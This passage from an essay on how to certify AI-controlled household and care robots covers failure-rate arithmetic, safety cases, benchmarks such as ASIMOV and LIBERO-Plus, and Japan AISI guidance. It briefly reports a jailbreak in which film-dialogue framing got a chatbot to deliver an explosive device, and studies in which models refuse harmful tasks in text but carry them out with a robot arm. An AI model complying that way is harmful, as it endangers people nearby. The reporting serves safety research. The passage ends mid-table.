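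Such a calculation leaves out the kind of failure that occurred in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. According to Ladkin, the car's sensors had detected her, but the software's classification of her kept changing and resetting during the last five seconds. Uber had also disabled the automatic braking system installed by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, and Uber's own system braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. Failure rates for sensors and relays would not have predicted this sequence. The accident also offers some support for the first view, since a simpler brake was available and Uber had turned it off.

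The car industry now treats the two kinds of problem separately. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics, while ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, in which a system works as built but is not good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI and works together with the other two.

### Three million hours without a failure

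If engineers cannot calculate the rate from the parts, they can try to measure it. Suppose a stop function that relies on a network has to meet performance level d, which allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. If the true rate is λ failures per hour, the probability of running for *T* hours without one is

e^(−λ*T*)

With λ at exactly one per million hours, this probability falls to 5 per cent after about three million hours. If the robot runs that long without a dangerous failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below the limit. For one robot running day and night, this would take 342 years. A single failure in that time would raise the required total to about 4.7 million hours. Level e would require ten times as long.

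A fleet of a thousand tray robots, each running twelve hours a day, would finish the test much sooner, in about 250 days. But the residents would be taking part in the test, so the manufacturer would have to keep them safe by other means. It could run the network in the background while a conventional scanner stops the robot, then check later whether the network would have stopped it too.

Someone would then have to determine the correct answers. At one minute of review per hour of recordings, three million hours would take one reviewer about 28 years of full-time work. TR 5469 calls it infeasible to prepare enough correct answers to test every outcome during development.

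A laboratory test with recorded pictures is quicker but usually proves much less. If the network finds the person in all of 100,000 test encounters, it could, at 95 per cent confidence, miss up to about three people in 100,000. For a robot that meets ten people an hour, that is about one miss every 3,300 hours, which is too many even for performance level a. Counting every video frame as a separate test doesn't help much. A camera may record 36,000 frames an hour, but a blanket that hides someone from the network in one frame will probably hide them in the next.

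Car makers in China are considering a much lower reliability target. 王 (2026), in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, reports on a planned international standard for AI in cars. Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gave a limit of one incident per 10,000 operating hours for automated driving, which the standard would divide among the AI subsystems. Demonstrating this for the whole car would take about 30,000 hours without an incident. If ten subsystems shared the limit equally, each would need 300,000 hours. The allowed rate is a hundred times higher than at level d, though the comparison is rough because an incident may not be the same as a dangerous failure.

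The method is also in dispute. Ladkin wrote in 2024 that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not work for software whose internal operation nobody can analyse, and that statistical evaluation of safety software was controversial. The formula assumes a constant failure rate and unchanging conditions, but conditions in a home change, for example when someone adds a rug.

### When the network changes

The evidence applies to one trained network, and manufacturers tend to replace theirs often. Ladkin, in *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, mentions research at Cambridge in which networks behaved differently when trained on the same data in a different order. A manufacturer that retrains its network to fix one mistake therefore cannot assume that everything else still works.

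If the thousand tray robots received a new network every month, each version would collect about 360,000 hours before being replaced. Even without a single failure, the manufacturer could show only that the rate was at most eight dangerous failures per million hours, which is performance level b. Because each new version would restart the count, the manufacturer would never reach level d, however long the fleet ran.

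For a network that only detects people, engineers can partly solve this problem by running the new version on the old recordings and checking its output. The test stays fair only if the developers do not tune the network to pass it, and TR 5469 suggests that separate teams or organisations do the testing.

This works less well for a learned controller. If the new version turns left where the old one turned right, the cameras will record different pictures from then on, so the old recordings no longer apply. Ladkin draws a similar distinction between an "oracular" component, which answers questions about the world, and a controller whose commands affect what its sensors measure next. The second view is therefore much more practical for the software that finds Mrs Ito than for the software that moves the arm towards her.

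### What can shorten the test

Simulation saves the most time. A thousand simulated robots, each running a hundred times faster than real life, could complete three million hours in 30 hours. Engineers can also simulate situations that would be too dangerous to stage, and the simulator provides the correct answers to check the robot's against. But the results apply only to the simulated world. If its designers always left people's feet sticking out from under the blanket, three million hours of testing would never include a fully covered person. TR 5469 therefore recommends validating the simulator against real measurements and keeping some physical tests for problems that nobody thought to simulate.

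It also suggests testing rare but serious situations more often than they occur. To show that a network misses fewer than one in a hundred people under blankets, engineers need about 300 such tests without a miss. In the office from the earlier example, they would have to wait for three million encounters to see that many cases, but with volunteers and blankets they could finish in a few days. This saves work only for situations already on the engineers' list.

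Redundancy prevents fewer misses than it seems to. If two networks each miss one person in a thousand and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same person once in a million. But if 5 per cent of each network's misses are shared, both miss the same person about once in 20,000. TR 5469 recommends different teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors to make shared mistakes less likely. It also notes that pictures altered to fool one network generally fool networks with a different design. A thermal camera, which does not depend on the room's lighting, would probably help more than a second network using the same dark picture.

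A runtime monitor checks the network while the robot works. It might look for pictures unlike the training data, or for signs that the network is uncertain, and stop the robot if it finds any. If the monitor caught nine out of ten misses, the network would need to show only a tenth of the reliability, about 300,000 hours without a failure.

The engineers would first have to prove that the monitor is that good. For 95 per cent confidence, they would need to test it on at least 29 independent misses and see it catch every one, but a good network produces few misses. TR 5469 warns that networks often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence. A more sensitive monitor also raises more false alarms. If it checks ten pictures a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, the robot will stop for no reason about every 17 minutes.

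Limits on operating conditions reduce the variety that engineers have to test. If the tray robot works only in good light, they do not have to test it in the dark. The robot must also be able to enforce the limit. A cheap light sensor can stop it when somebody turns off the lamp, but no equally simple sensor detects a person lying under a blanket. Narrower conditions also do not reduce the number of hours needed to show a given failure rate, though they make those hours more representative.

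### Safety cases

Since no single test is enough, engineers combine their evidence in a safety case, also called an assurance case. This is a structured argument that starts with a broad claim about safety and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For the tray robot's person detector, the smaller claims might be:

1. The hazard analysis includes every situation in which missing a person could injure them.
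2. The test data represent those situations as they occur in care homes.
3. In the tests, the network missed people no more often than the limit allows.
4. The monitor and the light sensor stop the robot when conditions differ from those in the tests.
5. If the network still misses someone, the robot's low speed and light construction keep the injury minor.

TR 5469 uses such an argument to connect technical limits, for example a limit on the network's uncertainty, with general rules for acceptable risk such as ALARP. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the catalogue entry for ISO/PAS 8800, likewise describes properties of AI systems that car makers can use to argue convincingly that no unreasonable risk remains. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* applies this approach to a learned program that estimates a battery's charge. This is a much easier case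 than detecting people, because engineers can compare each estimate with a measured charge.

The main objection to safety cases is that they depend on judgement. Only the third claim in the list comes with a number, and that number means little if the second claim is wrong. The argument is usually written by the manufacturer, which wants to sell the robot. The manufacturer may not notice that the argument leaves out a situation, and a long, tidy document can make a weak argument look stronger.

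Supporters can reply that conventional safety engineering also depends on judgement. ISO concedes that estimates of risk are subjective, and engineers using IFA's points scheme for shared failures score their own countermeasures. A safety case at least shows where the judgements are, so an outside assessor can challenge the second claim without rejecting everything else.

This is a good reply, but the two are still not equivalent. Engineers have seen how relays and brakes behave over decades and have corrected many of their judgements from experience. They have much less experience with networks that recognise people in living rooms, and a retrained network may not behave like its predecessor.

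Manufacturers could gain this experience faster by putting predictions in the safety case and checking them after the sale. TR 5469 recommends using incident statistics from robots in operation as continuing evidence. If a manufacturer predicted at most one missed person per 100,000 hours, its thousand tray robots should miss no more than about 44 people in their first year. The manufacturer could check this only if the robots also recorded misses that hurt nobody, which would be most misses.

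## Third view: test the robot's judgement as well as its movements

Even a perfect person detector would not prevent a robot from bringing Mrs Ito her neighbour's pills. People who take the third view therefore want to test what a robot decides to do, as well as how it moves and stops. They argue that a robot acting on open instructions, such as "get her ready for lunch", does work that used to require a person. A care home hiring an assistant wants someone who can carry a tray, but who will also notice when a resident is choking and ask a nurse before handing out tablets. Road safety rules similarly require a test for the driver as well as an inspection of the car.

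Alexander Robey, a former postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a related argument in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*. Shutting a robot down at predefined limits was often enough when engineers could anticipate most of the risks, but robots controlled by AI need more layers of protection. In one case, someone got a chatbot to deliver an explosive device by framing the instructions as film dialogue, which bypassed the manufacturer's safeguards.

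### Semantic safety

Semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on the meaning of a situation rather than on speed or force. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, a 2025 paper by Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives household examples. A robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. The same arm movements would be fine with a saucepan or a guest who has no allergy. The paper describes such rules as common sense, but too numerous to list in full.

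Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoid robots carry coffee, make beds and bring residents water for their pills. The essay opens with a request for a "nice and toasty" bath. A robot running that bath would have to know that old skin burns easily, because hot water from the tap could scald someone even if the robot never touched them.

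Rachman and colleagues see reliability as a core need. If a robot acts as intended 99 per cent of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes a day. Even at 99.99 per cent, it would make one. Most of these mistakes might be harmless, such as dropping a spoon, so the count is a poor measure of danger until someone works out what each mistake could lead to.

### How Google DeepMind built its questions

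Sermanet and colleagues named their benchmark ASIMOV, after the novelist. They wanted dangerous scenes without putting anyone in danger, so they generated many of them:

1. They took a frame from a video of an ordinary home or office, recorded by a robot or by a person wearing a camera.
2. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text, suggested a risky addition, such as a small child next to the robot. An image generator added it.
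3. The model invented a role for the robot and several instructions, some desirable and some not.
4. People voted on which instructions were undesirable.

The robot's role can change the right answer. Picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be sensible for a demolition robot, but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table. The researchers also noticed that models could often answer without using the picture, so they wrote another 159 instructions by hand that required it, such as "Place finger under this".

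Other questions came from injury reports that about 100 American hospitals collect in their emergency departments. In one report, a mother had given her ten-year-old a teaspoon of synthetic dye by mistake. A model turned these reports into scenarios, with actions that would make the injury more or less likely. It made some questions harder by adding a fact that reversed the right answer.

Hospital records are a good source because they contain accidents that engineers might never think of. But they mostly show how people hurt themselves and each other, and a robot may make mistakes that no person would. Also, people labelled only 1,140 of the collection's roughly 2.9 million instructions, most of which are for training.

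### Written rules for robots

The model also used the same scenes to write rules, such as one that the robot should never point a running chainsaw at any living being. A program then went through thousands of such rules and added each one to a "constitution" only if it covered something new and caused no ethical conflict. Developers put the finished constitution in the model's prompt, and the model checks each instruction against it.

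The model revises a rule by generating a situation in which following the rule would lead to the wrong result, amending the rule to fit, and repeating. For example, Asimov's First Law could stop a robot surgeon from saving a patient, because surgery injures people. The amended version allows for minimising harm.

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions using the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. They ran each test twice. The second time, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. The scores show how often the model agreed with people, and guessing would score about 50 per cent.

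| Rules in the prompt | Ordinary test | Good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Short "good person" rule, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The generated constitution has the best average, but mainly because it helps a model that has been turned against its users. In the ordinary test, it scored only about four points higher than no rules, and the short rule did slightly better. Amending the Three Laws made them worse. The generated constitution is also about 298,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, and would slow the robot's responses. A much shorter set of 32 rules averaged 82.3 per cent.

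Written rules are useful because people can read and change them. A care home could add a rule about residents who must not have solid food, though few managers would read a set of rules as long as a novel to check for conflicts. The model can also apply a sensible rule badly. In a live trial over a video call, it objected to cutting a banana because its rules protected fragile items, and to cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues regarded the egg case as a moral question on which people disagree.

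They do not offer these constitutions for uses that need safety guarantees. For a finished robot, they suggest a separate, guarded "safety brain" that checks every instruction before it reaches the motors. This resembles the checking program in Sha's design, but the checker would be another large neural network, which engineers cannot verify in the way Sha requires.

### The scores of 2025 and the models of 2026

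Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) published a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* and tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Five people rated each written scenario and video.

| Part | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenarios | Name the most likely injury | 92.3% correct on average for the three leading models |
| The same scenarios | Judge how an action changes the danger | 74% correct for the best models |
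| 287 generated videos | Find the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | Within half a second in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 164 pictures, each with a limit on what the robot can handle | Point only to objects within the limit | Limit broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

In one task, the robot can lift 10 kilograms with each arm and nothing over 20 kilograms, and the model has to estimate from a picture which objects are too heavy. The most common errors concerned the robot's gripper, which suggests that the models knew more about household dangers than about grippers.

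Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test. Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2 on 30 July 2026. The model is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). IT Brief UK reported that Google called it its safest robotics model so far on ASIMOV-2.0. The release came with another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Explained*, this benchmark tests whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls (requests to run a function) from a vision-language-action model and asks a person for clarification when it should.

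In a demonstration, ER 2 halted a humanoid when someone came near and let it continue once the area was clear. However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the ability of the company's models to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A manufacturer would still need a conventional protective stop.

### From right answers to safe actions

A robot cannot reliably protect someone with a peanut allergy unless it can recognize that peanuts could kill them. A wrong answer to a question about this danger is therefore a good reason to keep a robot out of the kitchen, but a correct answer is much weaker evidence that the robot will act safely.

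One reason is that asking a model to name the most likely injury alerts it to a possible danger, whereas a robot clearing a table has to notice the hearing aid in the napkin without a hint. Another is that robots have to work from what they see. Jindal and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 points lower at recognising risks in videos than in text, and GPT-5 scored 40 points lower. Smaller, faster models also generally did worse, although a robot may need one to react in time.

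The model that answers the questions is sometimes separate from the one that moves the arm. ER 2 outputs only text, and a separate vision-language-action model can turn its instructions into movements. Even if ER 2 outputs the correct instruction to leave the knife alone, the second model may still pick it up.

Accuracy alone can also mislead. Of the 287 videos, 193 showed no realistic danger of injury, so a model that always answered "no danger" would be right 67 per cent of the time but would miss every dangerous case.

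Some researchers are moving towards tests of longer tasks and of behaviour. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgements do not adequately show whether a model makes safe decisions. Its benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that follow a situation over time. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) reports tests of robot controllers in a simulator based on Veo, Google's video generator. This comes closer to testing what a robot does, but engineers would have to check that spilled water and falling glasses behave in the simulator as they do in a kitchen.

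### The Japanese guide

Japan's AI Safety Institute looks at a wider range of harms in its July 2026 guide. Japan AISI divides the risks into three kinds, which can overlap:

- *Physical risks* include collisions, dropped objects and a humanoid that suddenly swings its arms.
- *Psychological risks* include bullying speech, pushy sales talk, and a robot that wins someone's sympathy to sell them things they do not need.
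- *Social risks* include constant recording, discrimination and criminals taking control of robots.

Japan AISI notes that psychological harm is harder to detect and measure than a bruise, and that responsibility for it is less clear. Japan AISI traces all three kinds of risk to four sources: the AI, the robot, the people who use it, and society. For example, a gap in the rules for robots on pavements is a social cause of a physical accident.

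The guide then sets out nine viewpoints for evaluating a robot. The examples below are based on its suggested checks.

| Viewpoint | Example of a check |
|---|---|
| Physical safety | The robot makes sure that a person is ready before handing something over |
| Sensible operation | It does not wait in front of an emergency exit |
| Stability | It stays upright after an emergency stop |
| Human involvement | Staff can step in, and the robot asks for help when unsure |
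| Privacy | It does not read out more personal details than necessary |
| Explainability | It tells people why it has stopped or refused a request |
| Verifiability | Its logs show what the AI ordered and which safeguards acted |
| Sound recognition and judgement | It asks again if an instruction is unclear |
| Suitable interaction | It makes its limits clear so that people do not trust it too much |

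The viewpoint on judgement is closest to the third view. A robot told to put a parcel in "the usual place" should ask where that is if it does not know. Testers examine the robot's internal reasoning if they can. Otherwise, they compare the robot's inputs with what it said and did, and look at the effect on the user.

The viewpoints came from trials of two kinds of robot with narrow jobs. One carries food in restaurants and takes spoken orders, and the other delivers parcels while a remote operator supervises several robots at once. Japan AISI intends its risk categories to apply to end-to-end models too, but it left vision-language-action models to a later edition, so the viewpoints are still untested on the robots that make the most decisions. The guide also leaves the pass criteria to whoever evaluates a particular use.

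### Whether people can anticipate the robot

The seventh assumption behind ISO 13482 is that people can anticipate what a robot will do. Suppose a designer expects nine in ten people to step aside when the tray robot approaches. If people come to trust the robot and only half of them move, five times as many people will stay in its way as the designer expected.

Japan AISI gives a possible example, in which a delivery robot and a pedestrian collided in Austin, Texas. The guide suggests that the pedestrian may have unconsciously expected the robot to get out of the way. The robot's operator, Avride, said that the pedestrian caused the collision. Whoever was at fault, each may have been relying on the other to move.

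People who know a robot well can also misjudge it. *Somatic Safety* (2025), a paper on dancers who worked in close contact with robots, describes a robot that played back the wrong recorded movement. The robot came surprisingly close to a table, and the operator pressed the emergency stop. A learned controller in a private home would be harder to predict, since these movements were recorded in advance and someone was watching. The incident does not show how often such surprises happen.

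*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for certifying robots, cites research which found that people often misread a robot's intentions, even in brief encounters. The robot's shape, movements and expressions all affected what people thought it would do. A robot that keeps learning could be especially hard to read. An interviewee in Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* pointed out that the makers of such a robot do not control the experiences it learns from.

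Some designs also encourage people to lower their guard. In *House Robots Are Coming—and They Will Be Dangerously Cute*, Calo describes the Familiar, a soft, furry, dog-sized robot from one of the creators of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. It uses AI to form close bonds with members of a household. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to ‘cuteness’ could open door for robots, Co-Director opines* (2026), Calo worries that people may form such bonds at the expense of their safety. His article is a warning and does not measure how much such a robot changes what people do.

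Evidence on these questions is still limited. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoids. Most dealt with physical safety and fewer with social and ethical questions, even though trust and people's sense of safety also affect how safe a robot is.

IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) presents the view of Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Lee objects that the proposed update of ISO 13482 covers hazards, risk assessment and situations of use, but has no limits, test methods or enforcement for the complexities of people and robots working together. If safety depends on a relationship, the same robot may be safe with one person and dangerous with another. A test before the sale also cannot cover later changes in how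 a person uses the robot. Mrs Ito might keep her distance in the first week and, after six months without an accident, start leaning on the robot to stand up.

Part of this criticism holds ISO responsible for enforcing safety, which is the job of governments. The 2024 draft also sets binding requirements for the reliability of safety functions. But making a brake reliable doesn't help people judge how much trust in the robot is too much. Designers can help by using lights or announcements, for instance, to show what the robot will do next. Eide and Holt would test whether care home residents understand such signals.

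### Certifying that a robot knows its authority

If a resident tells a robot, "Give me my insulin," Eide and Holt want it to recognise that it is not allowed to give out medicine, even if it can pick up the syringe. They want it to refuse politely, call a nurse and record what happened.

The proposal has three steps. The first tests the underlying model on ASIMOV-Agentic. The second certifies the complete robot, including whether it recognises when it should not act. The third authorises one robot to do one kind of task at one site, so permission to carry meals in a hospital would not cover a private home. Robots that learn on site would have less autonomy, because they may no longer behave as they did when assessed.

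The scheme would fill a gap, since a machine's certificate normally covers the product, not what the machine is authorised to do in a particular building. But the evidence for the scheme is weak. Eide and Holt argue that ASIMOV's high violation rates show that models fail the insulin test, but those rates came from tests in which models pointed at objects in pictures, mostly under physical limits such as weight, not from requests that exceeded a robot's authority. Eide and Holt also work for Wybe Labs, the company behind two of the scheme's three steps.

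Eide and Holt's example thresholds show how hard it is to measure good behaviour. To earn more lasting permission, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours and no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. Even with no interventions in 400 hours, the true rate could be as high as 0.75 per 100 hours at 95 per cent confidence, three times the threshold. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not validated these numbers.

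### Pass marks and gaming

An inspector can measure whether a robot stops within half a metre, but people disagree about what good judgement is, as the egg example shows. Jindal and colleagues avoided much of this disagreement by dropping scenarios their raters disagreed on. Doing so makes the official answers more trustworthy, but it also removes many of the cases that call for judgement.

Supporters of testing can reply that examiners already pass or fail drivers and nurses without agreeing on every question. Nearly everyone agrees about peanuts and insulin, so a test could allow no mistakes on those and leave the arguable cases to the customer. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported on a South Korean test of whether robots obey safety rules while they work, under the headline *"피지컬 AI 로봇, 단 한 번 실수해도 아웃"* (a robot is out after a single mistake). Examiners could also grade mistakes by the harm they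 might cause. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety research on AI-controlled robots, uses a scale that separates severe or irreversible injury from lesser injuries and near misses.

Human exams are only a partial guide to testing robots, because models may not generalise in the familiar ways people do. An examiner who watches a learner driver stop at three red lights can expect the same at the fourth, but a model may answer a hard question about poisons and then refuse to let anyone cut a banana. *From bits to atoms* also concludes that general common sense is not enough for specialised work, so a robot that passes a test for homes would need another for hospitals.

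The number of test questions also matters. Even if a model answered all 319 written scenarios correctly, its true error rate on similar questions could be almost 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A robot making ten such decisions a day could then make a mistake about every eleven days. Jindal and colleagues hope that better models will eventually meet standards such as ISO 13849-1. Showing that a model meets performance level d would again take about three million correct decisions in a row, assuming one such decision an hour and that every mistake is dangerous. Current benchmarks can identify a bad robot, but they are far too small to show that a good one is that reliable.

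Developers can also train a model for the test. Jindal and colleagues made 200 training examples with the method they had used to make the test pictures. Their own model, trained on these examples, broke the limits less often than any of the major models, and its ability to point at objects did not noticeably decline. It may really have learned to stay within a robot's limits, but because the training and test pictures were made the same way, the result does not show whether it would do so in a real kitchen.

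Independent testers could make the test harder to game by keeping their questions secret and staging some of them with real objects. They could also write new questions each year, drawing on the roughly 500,000 injuries that the American hospitals report annually. But a new set of questions may be easier or harder than the old one, so testers would have to give it to some older robots too before they could tell whether this year's robots were safer.

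## Can a robot's tasks and hazards be known before it is sold?

A manufacturer has to anticipate what its robot will encounter, whichever of the three views it takes. A safety layer blocks only the dangers its designers described, tests of a person detector cover only the situations in the test data, and an exam covers only what the examiners thought to ask. All three therefore depend, to different degrees, on three assumptions behind ISO 13482: the manufacturer knows the robot's tasks, people can list the hazards before the sale, and the robot doesn't change afterward.

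### A short list and an endless one

The tray robot meets these conditions fairly well. Suppose it has five tasks: loading, driving, serving, returning and charging. If the designers consider ten kinds of hazard and four groups of people for each task, they have 200 combinations to assess, which takes about a week at ten minutes each.

Other robots with narrow jobs are similar. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck et al., 2026) describes a German panel's three-year evaluation of a litter collector in parks, a floor sweeper in a station underpass and a robot that recommends books in a library. The panel could set a pass mark in advance for each safety test, such as the emergency stop. It still found hazards that factory standards would miss. For example, the litter collector might pick up someone's medical supplies, or knock over a charcoal grill and scatter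 the embers. When a robot does only one job, someone will probably think of hazards like these, and designers can then add them to the list.

Such a list is much harder to make for a robot that has an arm and accepts any spoken request. By combining one of 100 verbs with one of 300 household objects and one of 300 places or other objects, its owner could give it nine million different instructions. One assessor working full time would need about 83 years to spend a minute on each.

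Most of these instructions would be harmless or nonsense, but the dangerous ones are hard to find by looking at objects one at a time. Bleach and ammonia, for example, are ordinary cleaning products that produce a poisonous gas when mixed. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, add that whether a robot should do something can depend on who is involved and when. A robot may give whole blueberries to an adult but not to a one-year-old, and it may switch off a building's electricity only during scheduled maintenance. Like Sermanet and colleagues, they think there are too many such rules to list.

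A robot can also create hazards that have little to do with the request. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes several cases in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot in a simulated flat. The robot failed to close a running tap, and the sink overflowed. While putting away groceries, it left the refrigerator open for almost eight minutes. When it fried an egg, it turned the burner off about 90 seconds too late, and the egg charred. These were a few selected episodes, so they don't show how often such failures happen. But a list of dangerous requests would be incomplete, because a robot can also create hazards while carrying out a harmless request, such as making breakfast.

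### Intended use when the owner chooses the task

The manufacturer of an open-ended robot could state the intended use as "household tasks on request", but then it would have to assess nearly everything people do at home. It could instead list a few tasks in the manual. An unlisted task, such as sorting pills, would then count as misuse, but the manufacturer must also consider foreseeable misuse. If it advertises that the robot understands whatever its owner asks, it can easily foresee that owners will ask for things that are not in the manual.

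Sinha and colleagues describe misuse ranging from a careless user testing whether the robot will obey a mildly unsafe request, to an attacker who wants to hurt someone. In between are ordinary people who accidentally trigger unsafe behaviour with a request the designers never imagined. A manufacturer can predict that some people will make dangerous requests, but not what each request will be.

Researchers have repeatedly got robots run by language models to do harmful tasks, often with little effort. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave leading models five harmful tasks. Most sounded mundane, and the danger usually came from the object involved. Six models refused 72 per cent of the requests in text, but when they controlled a real robot arm, they refused in only 18 per cent of 612 trials.

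Some models did not recognise the object. Others named it correctly but did not work out what would happen to it, and a few seemed to understand and went ahead anyway. In one task that involved heating an unsuitable object, models complied in 174 runs and never mentioned the danger, though the same models mention it when asked in text. The 18 per cent is not a good estimate of how often a household robot would refuse, because it comes from only five tasks with one wording each. But models refused much less often when acting than in text, so a manufacturer should not rely on a model's safe behaviour in conversation to prevent dangerous actions by a robot.

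### What a manufacturer can still restrict

The manufacturer can make the list finite again by limiting what the robot will do. The table gives four ways to do this and a likely gap in each.

| Restriction | How the robot could enforce it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | It accepts only requests that match a fixed menu | "Clear the table" may include a carving knife |
| Rooms | A boundary on its map keeps it out of the bathroom | Someone leaves the bleach in the hall |
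| Objects | It grips only things it recognises as permitted | It mistakes a glass for a plastic cup |
| Users | It takes orders only from registered adults | A registered adult makes a careless request |

The room limit is the easiest to check because it doesn't depend on what anything means. Together, the limits can save a lot of work. Ten tasks, 50 objects and three rooms give 1,500 combinations, which one assessor could examine in about six weeks at ten minutes each. But as the AIST workshop on household AI acknowledged, there may be no demand for a robot this limited.

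Eide and Holt go further in their certification proposal. They deliberately provide no way to approve the highest of its six autonomy levels, fully open autonomy, because they think the available evidence cannot support approval.

Another option is to assess each request when the owner makes it. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) bases such a check, made before the robot starts a task, on ISO 12100's sequence of hazard, hazardous situation and harm. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) reports a small test on three household tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra refused none of 15 dangerous instructions and completed the harm in four trials. A separate check would have stopped all 15 without flagging any of the harmless comparison instructions.

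This is encouraging because asking the question separately seems to restore much of the caution that models show in text. But with only 15 trials, the check could still miss up to 18 per cent of similar instructions, at 95 per cent confidence. It would also have approved the request for breakfast. Using the check moves part of the risk assessment from engineers to a neural network in the customer's kitchen, so someone would have to show that the network is good at it.

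### When the kitchen looks different

Even a short list of tasks is useful only if the robot performs them in the customer's home as it did in the laboratory. The most systematic tests of whether it does are based on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Many vision-language-action models complete over 90 per cent of these tasks.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models while changing one condition at a time: the camera position, the lighting, the arrangement of objects, the wording of the instruction, the background, the arm's starting position, or the image quality. The benchmark has 10,030 variations. Its official rules, which *DIVA* (2026) describes, allow developers to train only on the original tasks, so the models are tested on changes they were not trained on.

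Later papers show how much newer models have improved. The table gives success rates in per cent for models including MCF-Proto, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026); w²VLA, from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026); and the model in *ΔWAM* (2026).

| Model | Camera | Lighting | Layout | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, 2025 | 13.8 | 85.0 | 68.9 | 58.8 |
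| OpenVLA-OFT, 2025 | 55.6 | 92.7 | 68.7 | 81.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with varied training, 2025 | 92.8 | 94.9 | 77.6 | 85.8 |
| MCF-Proto, May 2026 | 69.7 | 98.3 | 82.1 | 80.1 |
| w²VLA, June 2026 | 9.8 | 87.0 | 67.3 | 88.6 |
| ΔWAM, October 2026 | 60.9 | 86.8 | 58.4 | 91.2 |

With no changes to the test conditions, π0 succeeded in 94.2 per cent of runs and ΔWAM in 98.2 per cent. Changes in lighting now cause few problems, but moving the camera can still make an otherwise good model fail. Success under one kind of change is also a poor guide to success under another. A manufacturer that tested w²VLA only with different lighting and wording would miss how much worse it performs when the camera moves.

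The row with varied training is an exception to the official rules, because Fei and colleagues trained that model on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations with changes like those in the test. Its success with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. Such training can help a manufacturer that knows what will vary in its customers' homes, but it doesn't help with a change that nobody thought of, so the problem of the list remains.

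The size and combination of changes also matter. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports that its model's success rate fell from 90.5 per cent at the easiest of the benchmark's five levels to 56.3 per cent at the hardest. Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes reduced performance more than the separate results would predict. A real kitchen can easily have an unfamiliar lamp, a new table and a tilted camera at once.

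### Robots that ignored the instruction

The good scores for reworded instructions were partly misleading, because the models had largely learned which movement belonged to which scene. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models often went for the original object.

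*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tests this by moving the objects or asking for a different task in a familiar scene. Models that scored above 90 per cent on the original tasks failed almost completely on the changed ones. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (September 2026) compared its own model, PatchWAM, with several others and found that most ordinary vision-language-action models still had the same weakness.

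Two months later, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, reported a large improvement. They took a general reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it answers, and taught it to control an arm using reinforcement learning in simulation, without human demonstrations. Before each move, the model looks at the scene, reasons about it and chooses the arm's next position.

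| Controller | Original tasks | Objects moved | New task in the same scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 92.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PatchWAM | 98.4% | 8.8% | 5.0% |
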